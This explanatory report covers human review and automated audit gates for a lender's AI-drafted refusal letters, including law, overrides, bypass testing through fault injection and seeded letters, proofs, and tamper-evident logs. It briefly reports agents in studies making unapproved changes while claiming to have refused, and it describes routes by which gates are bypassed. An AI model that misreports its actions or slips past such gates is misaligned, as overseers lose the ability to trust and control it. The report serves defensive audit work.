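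The wider evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online pieceworkers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies of experts doing realistic tasks in their own field, evidence of the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for a lender whose reviewers know credit, but expertise doesn't help when reviewers never open the file, as happened with Cigna's directors, who were all doctors.

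Reviewers' behavior also changes over time, so testing human review only at launch is not enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their earlier habits. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs its own evaluation, since workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it.

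### The queue after an outage

Suppose the invented lender has five reviewers who can each spend six hours a day on cases that the audit stage has stopped. Reading a letter carefully takes three minutes, but a full check takes ten because the reviewer also has to find the factors behind the decision. Each reviewer can check 36 cases a day, so the team can check 180. The usual ten stopped cases a day take one person less than two hours.

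The four-hour outage leaves 1,667 cases waiting. If the lender can't run the repaired stage on them, the reviewers have to handle them. With ten new cases arriving each day, they reduce the backlog by 170 a day and need about ten working days to clear it.

By the third day, applicants are calling and managers are asking whether each case needs ten minutes. At one minute each, the team could finish in a day. But 22 or 23 of the waiting letters are defective. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of defects and a hurried one catches 10%, a careful team stops about 18 bad letters and a hurried team about two. The hurried team therefore sends out about 20 defective letters, each with a reviewer's signature, even though the pipeline failed closed as designed.

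The catch rates are invented, but reviewers can easily get into the habit of rushing. A reviewer who has signed 300 letters in a day without complaint will find it hard to explain why she should go back to 36.

The team can also be too small on ordinary days. It can review 180 cases a day, which is 1.8% of the lender's 10,000 daily decisions. If the audit stage regularly stops more than that, the queue never clears. The identity-checking pipeline Guda and colleagues described sent about one case in five to a person. At that rate, the lender would have 2,000 cases to review each day and would need 56 reviewers.

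Growth can slowly produce the same overload. In *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, Matthew Arthurs imagines an insurer whose AI system goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 while the review team stays the same size. The insurer reviews 10% of the decisions, then 5%, but can still show that it has a documented human review process.

### Protecting the ten minutes

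The lender can limit how many cases each reviewer receives, for example by having the software assign no more than 36 a day. When work piles up, the queue then gets visibly longer, whereas without a limit the reviews would get shorter without anyone noticing.

If the queue grows long enough, the lender will miss the 30-day deadline for notifying applicants. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, in which the team can clear about 3,570 cases. An outage of eight and a half hours would create that many. The lender should bring in trained staff or stop taking new applications well before the backlog reaches that size.

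Urgent cases should go first, such as those close to the deadline or those where the applicant will lose a house purchase without an answer. The rest need a maximum waiting time, or the least urgent might wait forever. The order also affects which mistakes the reviewers find. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, not just on their competence. If the lender put the letters its model was least sure about first, reviewers would reach the model's confident mistakes last.

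Seeded test cases are probably the most useful remedy, because they measure what the reviewers catch. The lender puts letters with known mistakes into the queue without telling the reviewers which ones they are. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of them has a 0.8% chance of missing three in a row, so three straight misses are good evidence that a reviewer has stopped reading. With one seeded letter in every 50, a reviewer with a full load gets three in just over four working days. The gate must block seeded letters even when a reviewer has signed a pass, or the test will send out bad letters.

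The software can also keep the "approve" button disabled until the reviewer has opened the credit file and the list of factors. By itself this is weak, since people learn to click through screens, as the Citigroup trader did with hundreds of warnings. It works better if the reviewer has to enter the main reason for the refusal, based on the file, before she sees the letter. That keeps her from simply agreeing with the letter, and the software can compare her reason with the one in it.

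A second reviewer raises the share of defects caught from 80% to 96% if the two work independently. A reviewer who can see the first one's signature is not working independently and may well assume the checking is done. Reviewing every case twice also halves the team's capacity to 90 cases a day, so the lender should reserve second reviews for decisions that do the most harm when wrong.

### What the law means by human involvement

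Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. The law has exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person affected can usually still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

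Because Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies are tempted to add a person who just signs off on them. Under the EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. SCHUFA supplied scores to banks, which decided on the loans. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a refusal would probably still fall under Article 22 if a credit officer made it but followed the score nearly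 every time.

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules allow significant automated decisions in more circumstances, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. People can still make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act also addresses rubber-stamping more explicitly than the old law by defining a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

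Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness. Once it applies, developers will have to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some uses of biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 ensures that overseers can reject an output, but it does not generally require anyone to approve each decision.

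US state rules on health insurance are stricter about who decides. Under the California statute in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. A later California law, in force since January 2025, bars AI tools from making such denials. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each denial individually, use independent medical judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have difficulty complying with that state's rules.

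None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, so the argument over 1.2 seconds has to go through the courts.

### Doubts about the human in the loop

Some financial regulators doubt that a human in the loop is much of a safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, considered retaining overall accountability more important.

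In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don't?*, Santoro argues that late human intervention is often too slow and inconsistent, and suffers from the same biases and information gaps that the system was meant to fix. He would put the effort into design. For example, if a dispatch system keeps sending police to minority neighbourhoods, its owners should correct the data and the measure of risk instead of asking officers to second-guess each recommendation. His examples come from policing and emergencies, where people have little time to think, whereas a lender has 30 days.

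The Berlin research institute HIIG concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, especially in ambiguous cases.

Accountability cannot replace a check on each letter. An executive who is accountable for the whole system has a good reason to pay for enough reviewers, but won't notice that one applicant's letter gives the wrong reason. Still, the officials are probably right about high-volume routine decisions, where a person who signs thousands of cases adds little more than a name. People are most useful on the cases that software can't settle, which are few enough for an organisation to spend ten minutes on each. The lender should therefore have software check every letter and send its reviewers only the ones it stops.

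A health insurer in California or Arizona can't divide the work this way for denials, because the law requires a clinician to review each one. It has to employ enough doctors or deny fewer claims. The former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx told ProPublica that reviewing every denial manually would be inefficient and would require hiring many more medical directors.

### Overrides

If a reviewer checks a stopped letter by hand and approves it, she has carried out the audit, and the letter has a pass. She overrides the audit only if she releases the letter without one. (People also use "override" for rejecting an AI system's recommendation, which is part of a reviewer's normal job.)

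Suppose the audit stage is down, no reviewer is free, and a refusal letter must go out tonight to meet the 30-day deadline. The head of credit, whom the lender's policy authorises to release letters in this situation, signs an override and records her name and the reason. The override covers only this letter and expires at midnight, so nobody can reuse it. When the stage is working again, someone outside her team runs the letter through it to find out whether she was right to release it, and the lender sends a correction if the letter fails.

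The lender also has to monitor how often people override the audit. Arthurs recommends tracking overrides of an AI system and treating a sudden rise as a reason for closer scrutiny, and this makes just as much sense for the audit.

A high override rate can be the audit stage's fault rather than the officers'. Suppose the stage fails 200 letters a day and officers override 190 of those verdicts. The lender can have someone thoroughly check 50 of the overridden letters. If 48 are correct, the stage is too strict and needs repair. If 30 are wrong, the officers are releasing letters that the stage was right to stop.

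Frequent overrides amount to a bypass when nobody decides each exception individually. An officer who signs 300 in a six-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read the letter, let alone the reason it failed. Overrides also amount to a bypass if the software fills in the reason or renews them when they expire. An officer who overrides every failure of one kind has in effect removed that part of the audit. Her authority to make exceptions doesn't cover this, so the people who own the policy have to change it openly or enforce it.

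If the law requires a check, the organisation cannot authorise anyone to skip it. In California, an insurer's head of claims cannot sign a medical denial in place of a clinician, even if she records her reasons.

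## Testing whether the audit can be skipped

Suppose the invented lender gives its audit stage 1,000 refusal letters with known mistakes, and the stage stops 980 of them. The lender learns that its audit catches about 98% of bad letters, but not whether a letter can skip the audit, because its testers handed every letter straight to the audit stage. Customer-service staff could have been mailing unaudited letters with the resend tool throughout the test.

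To find out whether the audit can be skipped, the lender has to test the pipeline around it. It can list the paths to release, read the code, make parts of the pipeline fail on purpose, plant letters that must not go out, and compare the letters sent with those that passed the audit. Each method misses something that another can find.

### Listing every path to release

The list is easiest to make by working backwards from the mailing service. The lender identifies which programs and people hold a login the service accepts, then what can send input to those programs, and so on back to the application form. Following the official route forward from the application form would miss the resend tool.

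In *Who Holds the Pen?*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents. Their software turns a task's written requirements into obligations and determines whether the agent has met them, instead of taking the agent's word for it. For some actions, they also guarantee that the agent can't perform the action without authorisation. Before giving that guarantee, they drew a graph of everything the agent could reach, including tools, file stores and ways to start other programs. An action qualified only if every path to the same effect required authorisation. For the lender, a refusal sent by email has the same effect as one sent by post, so both belong on the list.

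They then ran 1,628 tests:

| Type of test | Tests | Bypasses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 220 | 0 |
| Alternate path to the same effect | 176 | 2 |
| Path handling | 264 | 3 |
| Starting another program | 132 | 4 |
| Malformed request | 220 | 0 |
| Permission used outside its scope | 220 | 0 |
| Outdated permission | 220 | 0 |
| Fallback path | 176 | 2 |

Direct access, malformed requests and misused permissions produced no bypasses in 880 tests. All 11 bypasses came from the other 748 tests, and starting another program was the most successful method, working in 3% of attempts. A lender that tests only whether its gate rejects bad passes would test the part least likely to fail.

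Li and colleagues excluded the affected paths and surfaces from their claim, and they report no unresolved bypass on the surfaces it covers. The same tests decided which surfaces to exclude, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. A fresh set of tests on the remaining surfaces would be more convincing. The claim also covers only 110 of the 250 mandatory obligations. For the other 140, the software checks the result after the action, which is fine in an isolated workspace but too late for actions such as mailing a letter, which can't be undone.

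A list also covers only the routes somebody has thought of. The lender can find some of the others by changing the mailing service's password and seeing what stops working.

### Reading the code

Someone has to read the code on each route for places where a missing answer can turn into a pass. These include swallowed exceptions, default values such as a verdict field that starts as "pass", and early returns, which leave a function before the check runs. For example, a programmer might write "if this letter is a reprint, return pass" to save time, but if the resend tool marks every letter as a reprint, all resent letters skip the check.

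*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) documents such a review unusually well. Khurdi built software to measure how often AI agents damage a simulated company's records. Before the review, Khurdi had found two faults in the test software it was built on. One repeated a failed run up to five times and kept only the last attempt. The other replaced a tool's error message with an empty object, so the agent couldn't tell that anything had gone wrong. Khurdi then read every file in scope and classified each place where the software catches or drops an error, retries, or falls back to a default.

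The software handled errors in 76 places across 22 files, and 36 of those places were in Khurdi's own code. In 41 places, the error stopped the program or appeared in the records. In 24 it disappeared silently, and in three the software recorded it but the agent couldn't see it. The remaining eight were trivial defaults. More than a third of the error handling therefore hid errors, even though the project's author cared a great deal about measurement.

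Most of the silent places were harmless or had another safeguard behind them, and Khurdi concluded that the collected results were sound. The review still led to four new guards. One deals with a possible typo in a checker's settings. If the settings named a server that didn't exist, the software would have silently dropped the checker, which could have turned a failure into a pass. No checker had the typo, but the software now stops if one does.

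Reading code doesn't help when the code isn't available. The simulated company ran on closed server images, and Khurdi had to run them to discover that a database tool returned at most 100 rows for any query without an explicit limit. If the lender checked its mailed letters through such a tool, it would check only the first 100 and not know that it had missed the rest.

Testers also need to read a pipeline's settings. In the robot pipeline that Conner and colleagues built, an incomplete result from one check can stop the pipeline, but only if someone has turned that option on.

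### Breaking the audit on purpose

In fault injection, testers deliberately cause a failure to see how the rest of the system responds. The lender could put a small program between the pipeline and the audit stage that delays, drops or alters the stage's answers. The pipeline should hold the letter whatever the fault.

Crashes and timeouts are the obvious faults to try, but they are also the easiest for a pipeline to notice. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) injects only failures that look like success. The tool's reply carries the standard success code and has the right format, but the content is empty or incomplete. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven kinds of fault, including changed formats, outdated content and contradictory evidence, and tests plausible but wrong answers separately because they raise no ordinary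 error. A similar list for the lender might look like this:

| Injected fault | Careless code that would release the letter |
|---|---|
| No answer in time | Carries on after the timeout |
| Crash | Catches the exception and leaves the list of problems empty |
| Empty reply with a success code | Reads "no problems listed" as a pass |
| Only three of four reasons checked | Looks for a fail and finds none |
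| Yesterday's pass for the same case | Compares case numbers but not the letter's hash or the expiry time |
| A pass and a fail together | Uses whichever comes first |
| An unknown verdict, such as "PASS_PENDING" | Looks for the letters "PASS" |

Li and colleagues tested how their software handled outdated results by making 248 changes to things that earlier results depended on, such as files or settings. The software invalidated all 595 affected results. When they switched invalidation off, all 248 changes left outdated evidence that the software would have accepted.

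The testers also have to change the verdict itself. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026) reruns a pipeline for monitoring cryptocurrency transactions with one component's output replaced, to find out whether that component affected the decision. A flag raised by one model has no effect if a later gate cancels it. The lender can check whether the audit's verdict is binding by replacing a pass with a fail and seeing whether the letter still goes out.

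The choice of faults affects what testers find. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares two ways of generating faults for OpenStack, a widely used cloud platform. On the same functions, faults written by language models caused more visible crashes, while faults made from fixed rules revealed more silent data corruption. Only 39 of the 43 rule-based faults and 77 of the 79 model-written ones took effect. Testers need to confirm that each fault occurred, because a clean result is meaningless if it didn't. In OpenStack's storage service, exception handlers often contained the error and let work continue. Cloud providers want this behaviour, but testers need to look for it in an audit stage because it could let work continue without an audit.

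### Faults that leave the result unchanged

Testers also need to know which kind of check will reveal a fault. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CascadeLedger*, studied systems that send a question to a small language model first and pay for a larger one only if necessary. They planted faults in the records of these systems, such as a timeout relabelled as a successful call, and tried increasingly strict checks on the same records:

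| What the checker examined | Recorded faults detected | Unrecorded faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer, number of calls and cost | 0% | 0% |
| Format of the records | 36.2% | 0% |
| Format, and fingerprints tying each result to its source | 57.5% | 0% |
| All of this, plus the order of events, payments and budget | 99.8% | 0% |
| All of this, plus paired reruns | 99.8% | 99.8% |

None of the checks raised a false alarm. The unrecorded faults were programs that read something they weren't yet allowed to access, such as the correct answer, without leaving a record. Hu and colleagues caught them by running each program twice with the same visible information but a different hidden value. If the program acted differently, it must have read the hidden value.

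The lender can also do the reverse, keeping the letter the same and changing the factors behind the refusal. If the verdict is still a pass, the stage did not check those factors. This test would expose the check described earlier that compares a letter with itself.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often a fault changed the conclusion. They fixed a rule in advance for choosing the better of two ways of routing questions, then applied it to the faulty records and to the corrected ones. The conclusion changed in 784 of 2,304 comparisons, or 34%. In the other 66%, someone looking only at the conclusion would have missed the fault. A skipped audit would be even harder to notice at the lender, where 96% of letters are correct before anyone checks them. Most letters that skip the audit will therefore be correct, and neither complaints nor error rates will reveal the gap quickly.

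The researchers made the planted faults themselves, so they also collected 128 real ones from eight software projects. The full set of checks caught 99.2% of these, compared with 78.1% for the logs alone. However, the causes of the 128 faults fell into only 14 distinct groups, so the test is smaller than it appears.

### Letters that must be stopped

Testing whether a letter can bypass the audit requires seeding it with a crude mistake. A letter that gives "TEST: DO NOT SEND" as the reason for refusal would fail any working check, so if it goes out, either the audit didn't happen or failing it didn't stop the letter. Subtle mistakes measure how carefully reviewers read, but if a letter with a slightly wrong reason goes out, the lender can't tell whether the letter skipped the audit or the audit missed the error.

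Subtle planted errors are still useful for testing the audit itself. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) gives an auditing model corrupted reports that satisfy each rule individually but can't be true as a whole.

The lender should send a crude letter by every route on its list, including the resend tool, the overnight batch and the form that staff use for corrections. Unlike reading the code or testing only the audit stage, this tests whole routes with their real settings. It won't find a route missing from the list. It can also mislead if some program treats test customers differently, for example by holding their letters for a reason unrelated to the audit.

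Seeds also need their own test to confirm that they would get through if the check were missing. *ZeroGate* includes such a test. Its gate refused all 1,360 requests it should have refused, but versions of the policy with a check removed let some through: 140 without the check that the action matches the approval, 240 without the checks for outdated information, and 80 without the check for a receipt. The lender can run the same kind of test in a copy of its pipeline by switching off the gate and confirming that the test letters go out.

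### Comparing what went out with what passed

In live operation, the lender can check whether every letter actually mailed has a valid pass or an authorised override. Because this comparison starts from the mailed letters, it can reveal a bypass route that nobody thought of. But it finds the bypass only after the letter has gone, and it can't detect a formally valid pass that came from a check that tested nothing.

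The list has to come from the mailing service, since a gate has no record of letters that bypassed it. Khurdi's experiments show how misleading other accounts can be. One task included a change that needed an advisory board's approval, which nobody had given. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change and also produced a statement that it had refused. Khurdi found these violations by comparing copies of the database from before and after each run, whereas anyone grading the transcripts would have counted them as safe refusals.

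The simulated company's own checks had a similar gap, since they covered only the fields the task was about. Of 58 damaging runs on this task, they scored 21 as successes because the agent had changed something else, such as the description of the change. Similarly, a lender that matches letters by case number alone could miss a letter whose text changed after it passed the audit.

All of this assumes that the mailing service's list is accurate. Hu and colleagues make the same assumption about their recorder. If the recorder falsified both an event and its fingerprint, their checks would not detect it.

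### What zero bypasses proves

Suppose the lender injects 300 timeouts, each on a different letter, and the pipeline holds all 300 letters. If the chance of a release were 1%, the chance of 300 holds would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance of a release is below 1%.

In general, if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which

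(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

This bound is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 clean trials support a rate below 0.1%. The shortcut is too pessimistic when *n* is small. With five clean trials it gives 60%, while the exact bound is 45%, as Khurdi points out.

These bounds can still allow several unaudited releases a year. The lender's audit stage gives no answer about 3,650 times a year. If all of these were timeouts, 300 clean trials would be compatible with 36 unaudited releases a year, and 3,000 with three or four. The bounds also apply only to the faults the lender tested, so 3,000 trials with timeouts give it no information about how the pipeline handles empty replies.

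The trials also have to be independent. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tests a rule that accepts a signed record only if its clock is within 300 seconds of the verifier's. It tries 13 clock errors, 1,000 times each, and all 1,000 runs for each error give the same result. The software always gives the same answer to the same input, so each set of 1,000 counts as one trial for the 3/*n* rule. The test is still useful because it tries clock errors of both 299 and 301 seconds, which confirms that the limit is where it should be.

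For its 1,360 correct refusals, *ZeroGate* gives an upper limit of 0.282%, using a slightly more cautious formula, and warns that the cases are closely related. They came from 68 templates, each rewritten for four kinds of action and repeated five times. If only the templates count as independent, the upper limit is about 4.4%.

Repeating the same test does help when the system's behaviour varies. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of Khurdi's nine models, damaged records in 5 of 32 runs of the task that needed board approval. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time, and it takes 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. One clean run is therefore very little evidence that an AI agent with access to the lender's mailing tools won't use them.

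### What a proof adds

A proof covers every case, including those no tester would think of. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (2026) uses two automated provers on a gate for AI agents. One shows, in a logical model of the gate, that a fail-closed gate never approves an action when it can't get a proper answer. The other checks the software's actual decision function for every possible input. The working program calls that same function, so the version checked can't differ from the version used.

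The proof assumes that the gate is set to fail closed. The paper also confirms that the gate can be set to fail open, so the result depends on nobody choosing that setting.

A proof can leave out what an auditor wants to know. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) proves that once one stage of its pipeline has blocked an action, no later stage can allow it, but it leaves the question of what happens when a stage raises an exception to future work. Guda and colleagues' theorem assumes that every call uses the controlled path, so it does not cover calls that bypass that path.

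Proofs and tests suit different parts of the pipeline. The lender's gate is a few lines long, so the lender can realistically prove that it fails closed. But the lender can only investigate and test whether anything besides the gate can reach the mailing service, because that depends on passwords, settings and forgotten servers.

### Stages that pass alone and fail together

The lender's gate accepts a pass only if its policy number matches the policy in force. If the service that supplies policy numbers goes down, the audit stage signs passes with a blank policy number. The audit stage's team knows and accepts this because the gate will reject a blank number. The gate's team tested this by giving the gate a pass with a blank number, and the gate held the letter.

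But they ran the test while the policy service was working. When the service is down, the gate's request for the policy in force also returns a blank. The two blanks match, so the letter goes out without being checked against any policy. Each team's test was reasonable, but neither could have found this fault.

Solozobov argues that failures of this kind pass from one layer to the next and combine in ways that no single component detects. Hu and colleagues measured something similar by planting faults, some of which appeared only when two hidden values changed together. Reruns that changed one value at a time detected none of these faults, and reruns that changed both detected 99.3%.

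Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, but the lender can prioritize services that several stages share, such as the policy service, which both the audit stage and the gate rely on.

### When to test again

A clean result applies to the version the lender tested. If the lender changes the model, the vendor or a setting, the count of clean trials goes back to zero.

A very small change can make a program unsafe when it crashes. *Safe by Accident* (2026) crashes programs written by language models, runs them again and examines what they leave behind. It compares two configurations that differ only in one guarantee, which a software library provides by default, and finds that the programs' safety depended on that guarantee. A programmer who changed the library's settings would have had no reason to expect the change to affect crash safety.

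A new model can fail on different tasks than the model it replaces. In Khurdi's study, the smallest model did damage on 7 of 20 tasks and the most capable on one, but the tasks on which they did damage also differed from model to model. A lender that replaces the model behind its agent can't assume that the old test cases still cover the risky actions.

The pipeline may also switch to another vendor when the first one fails, so the backup needs the same tests as the main service. *ContinuityBench* (2026) uses a fixed list that specifies, for each of 150 conversations, the turn at which the first vendor fails and which vendor takes over. The failures are timeouts, server errors and rate-limit errors. If the lender runs the same list of failures before and after each change, any difference in the results is probably due to the change.

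Some retesting can be built into the software. Khurdi's repair of the retry fault overrides a setting in someone else's code. Each time the program starts, it checks that the setting still exists, so an update that renames the setting visibly stops the program instead of quietly bringing the fault back.

### Testing without harming applicants

Most fault injection should run in a copy of the pipeline, with invented applicants and a mailing service that prints no letters. But some tests have to run on the live system, because copies tend to differ from it in the things that cause bypasses, such as passwords, network rules and old scripts.

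A common first step is shadow mode, in which the gate records what it would have decided but doesn't stop anything. *ZeroGate* notes that this can reveal missing connections and wrong settings but can't show that the gate prevents anything. Before a company relies on such a gate, *ZeroGate* proposes that it should:

- try to call the destination directly, using the agent's real login
- stop the gate and confirm that no other program can send the protected action
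- try changed contents, outdated evidence and passes that have already been used
- compare the actions at the destination with the gate's records.

Any unexplained bypass would block the launch. These tests are proposals, and *ZeroGate* reports no results for them. It also acknowledges that its research version wouldn't stop a hostile program that holds the gate's credentials. It does report results for ten smaller fault cases, each run once. In one, eight processes tried to use the same pass at once and only one succeeded, as intended.

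The lender can run the live versions of these tests with an invented applicant at its own office address, so that only a colleague reads any letter that goes out. It also makes sure that no enquiry reaches a credit bureau under a real person's name, and leaves the case out of its lending statistics.

For tests that need real letters, the lender can use ones that have already passed the audit. It hides the pass from the gate for a few minutes and checks whether the gate holds the letter. The applicant gets an audited letter whether or not the gate works, and a working gate delays it by only a few minutes. The lender should leave out any letter close to the 30-day deadline, and one person should be able to end the test at once.

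### A test plan for the lender

| Step | What the lender does | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Routes | Lists every route backwards from the mailing service, then changes the password and sees what stops working | Every route goes through the gate |
| Code and settings | Reads every place that catches an error, sets a default or returns early | No missing answer can become a pass |
| Faults, in a copy | Injects 3,000 timeouts and 300 of each of the other six faults | The gate holds every letter |
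| Combinations, in a copy | Takes down the policy service, the credit-file service and the record of used passes in turn, with the audit stage healthy and with each of the seven faults, on 20 letters each time | The gate holds every letter |
| Direct attempts, live | Stops the gate briefly and tries to mail a test letter with each program's own login | The mailing service refuses |
| Seeded letters, live | Sends one crude test letter a day by each route | The gate holds every letter |
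| Comparison, live | Matches the mailing service's list with passes and overrides every night | No letter lacks both |

The tests in the copy total 5,280 trials (3,000 + 1,800 + 480). At ten seconds each, with twenty running at a time, they take about 44 minutes, so the lender can run them before every change to the pipeline. Reading the code takes longer, but after the first review someone only has to read the changes.

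If a test letter gets out, the lender closes that route and audits every letter that has used it since the last clean test. If the lender sends a test letter every day, it has to audit at most one day's letters.

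## Records that show every decision was audited

The lender's tests show only how its pipeline behaves now, so an examiner who asks in March about October's refusal letters has to rely on the audit records.

Audit records lack integrity if someone has altered them, and they lack completeness if some decisions have no record. Suppose a lender mailed 5,000 refusal letters in one day and holds 4,990 audit records, each exactly as the audit stage wrote it. Those records have integrity but are incomplete, so ten applicants may have received unaudited letters.

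A tamper-evident log isn't necessarily complete, though a lender that buys one could easily assume it is. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a log design for AI agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal because it protects the events that reach the recorder but can't ensure that all of them do.

### What each safeguard can reveal

The usual way to protect integrity is a hash chain. The software computes a hash for each record from the record's own text and the hash of the record before it:

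*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *r*ₙ is the *n*th record and H is the hash function. If someone edits record 300, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of record 301. Deleting record 300 breaks the chain at the same place.

But anyone who can write to the whole log can change a record and then recompute every later hash, which takes a computer less than a second for a day's records. Someone can also delete the last 50 records, and the shorter chain will still be valid. And if the audit stage never wrote a record, the chain links the records before and after it and has no visible gap.

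Sequence numbers can reveal a missing audit record, but only if the lender's drafting software numbers each letter before the audit. A letter without a record then leaves a gap in the log, such as 4,411 followed by 4,413. If the log instead assigns numbers as it writes records, there is no gap, because an unwritten record never gets a number. *HANSARD* (2026), an architecture for investigating what AI agents did, places separate "witness" software at five points, including every model call and tool call. Each witness numbers what passes through it, so a missing event shows up as a gap. Events in a channel without a witness get no numbers, so their absence from the log leaves no gap. The lender's resend tool, which could produce its own letters, would be such a channel.

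A signed receipt establishes who produced a record. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes one for every action an agent wants to take. After a governance service has judged the action, the software creates a receipt listing the action, the agent's permission, the version of each policy, the judgments and the outcome. The agent signs the receipt, and the service then signs all of it, including the agent's signature, so any later change invalidates the service's signature. An auditor can check both signatures, retrieve the old policies and recompute the decision. Kaul and colleagues assume that every action goes through the service, and they have not yet reported test results.

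A receipt can reveal an omission only if someone else keeps a copy. If the mailing service stores the receipt for each letter, the lender can't delete its own copy unnoticed. It also matters who can sign. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a book-length design that reports no measurements, gives the key that seals the log to a separate function. Someone who held both that key and the policy key could authorise an action and then erase the record of it.

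Outside time-stamps protect the log from tampering by the lender itself. Each night the lender sends the last hash in the chain to another company, which adds the time, signs both and returns them. The company receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the applicants. If anyone later removes or rewrites a record made before that time, recomputing the chain no longer produces the stamped hash. Up to 10,000 recent records can still be changed without detection if the stamps are nightly, or about 417 if they are hourly.

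*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) claims only that such timestamps prove a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since. Without an outside party, an append-only log may provide evidence of tampering, but the auditor still has to trust whoever runs it.

The lender may want to prove that one applicant's record is in the log without showing anyone else's. It can build a Merkle tree from the day's hashes by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left to stamp. To prove that a record is among the day's 10,000, the lender has to show at most 14 other hashes.

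| Safeguard | Omission it reveals | Omission it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash chain | A record deleted from the middle | Records cut from the end, a log rewritten throughout, a record never written |
| Numbers given to letters before the audit | A numbered letter without a record | A letter that never got a number |
| Signed receipts, with copies held elsewhere | A receipt that the lender lost or deleted | A letter for which nobody issued a receipt |
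| Outside time-stamps | Any deletion or rewriting before the last stamp | Changes since the last stamp, a record never written |

*Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs, from weakest to strongest, as unprotected, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. But even a lender with signed logs could have no record of the letters sent through the resend tool.

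### Two histories with the same reports

Better reports can't solve this problem. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows this for payments that AI agents request. In its example, a travel business's agent requests a $200 hotel payment, no reply comes, and the business pauses the agent. Before closing the trip's books, the business has to find out which payments have gone out and whether any still can. It can't learn either by pausing the agent, because the request may still be waiting at the payment provider.

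The researchers gave a checker the evidence an auditor would receive, namely reports on payments, sequence numbers and a claim that the service had stopped accepting new payments. This evidence did not show whether any payment had bypassed the service. Two histories could therefore produce identical evidence even though one contained an extra payment, and any checker relying only on that evidence must give both the same verdict. Their strict checker was right when no payment had bypassed the service, but when one had, it could mark the books complete with a payment missing. In a separate simulation, the service observed the same things in both runs, although the provider collected 200 cents in one and 300 in the other.

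This is a point of logic more than an experimental finding, so adding more signatures or stricter number checks wouldn't help. Coverage has to come from controlling the path, as in complete mediation. If every payment has to go through the service, Nandi and colleagues prove that the service can account for all of them by following three rules:

1. It records each payment's identity before granting permission to make the payment.
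2. To close the books, it stops new records and new permissions together.
3. It waits until every outstanding permission has been used up or irreversibly cancelled, and obtains a truthful result for every payment on the list.

The core of the proof is that a payment needs a permission and a permission needs a record, so every payment has a record. Once the books close, the list can't grow, and once no permissions remain, no further payment can happen. The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and the proof failed when they removed any one of eight premises. Like the proofs for other gates, it assumes that every route goes through the service. The experiments used a simulated payment provider.

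The lender could close its October records by having the gate stop accepting letters for October and then having the mailing service confirm or cancel each one still outstanding. The list would then be final. A timeout or a request to cancel wouldn't be enough, because the letter could still go out.

Evidence from outside the gate, such as the mailing service's list in the lender's nightly comparison, can distinguish the two histories. To test the claim that all of an AI agent's external actions are logged, Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, therefore checks the log against an independent record that every such action must reach. Even this can't rule out an action that avoided all the recorded paths. For example, if an employee prints a refusal at her desk and posts it on the way home, it appears in neither list.

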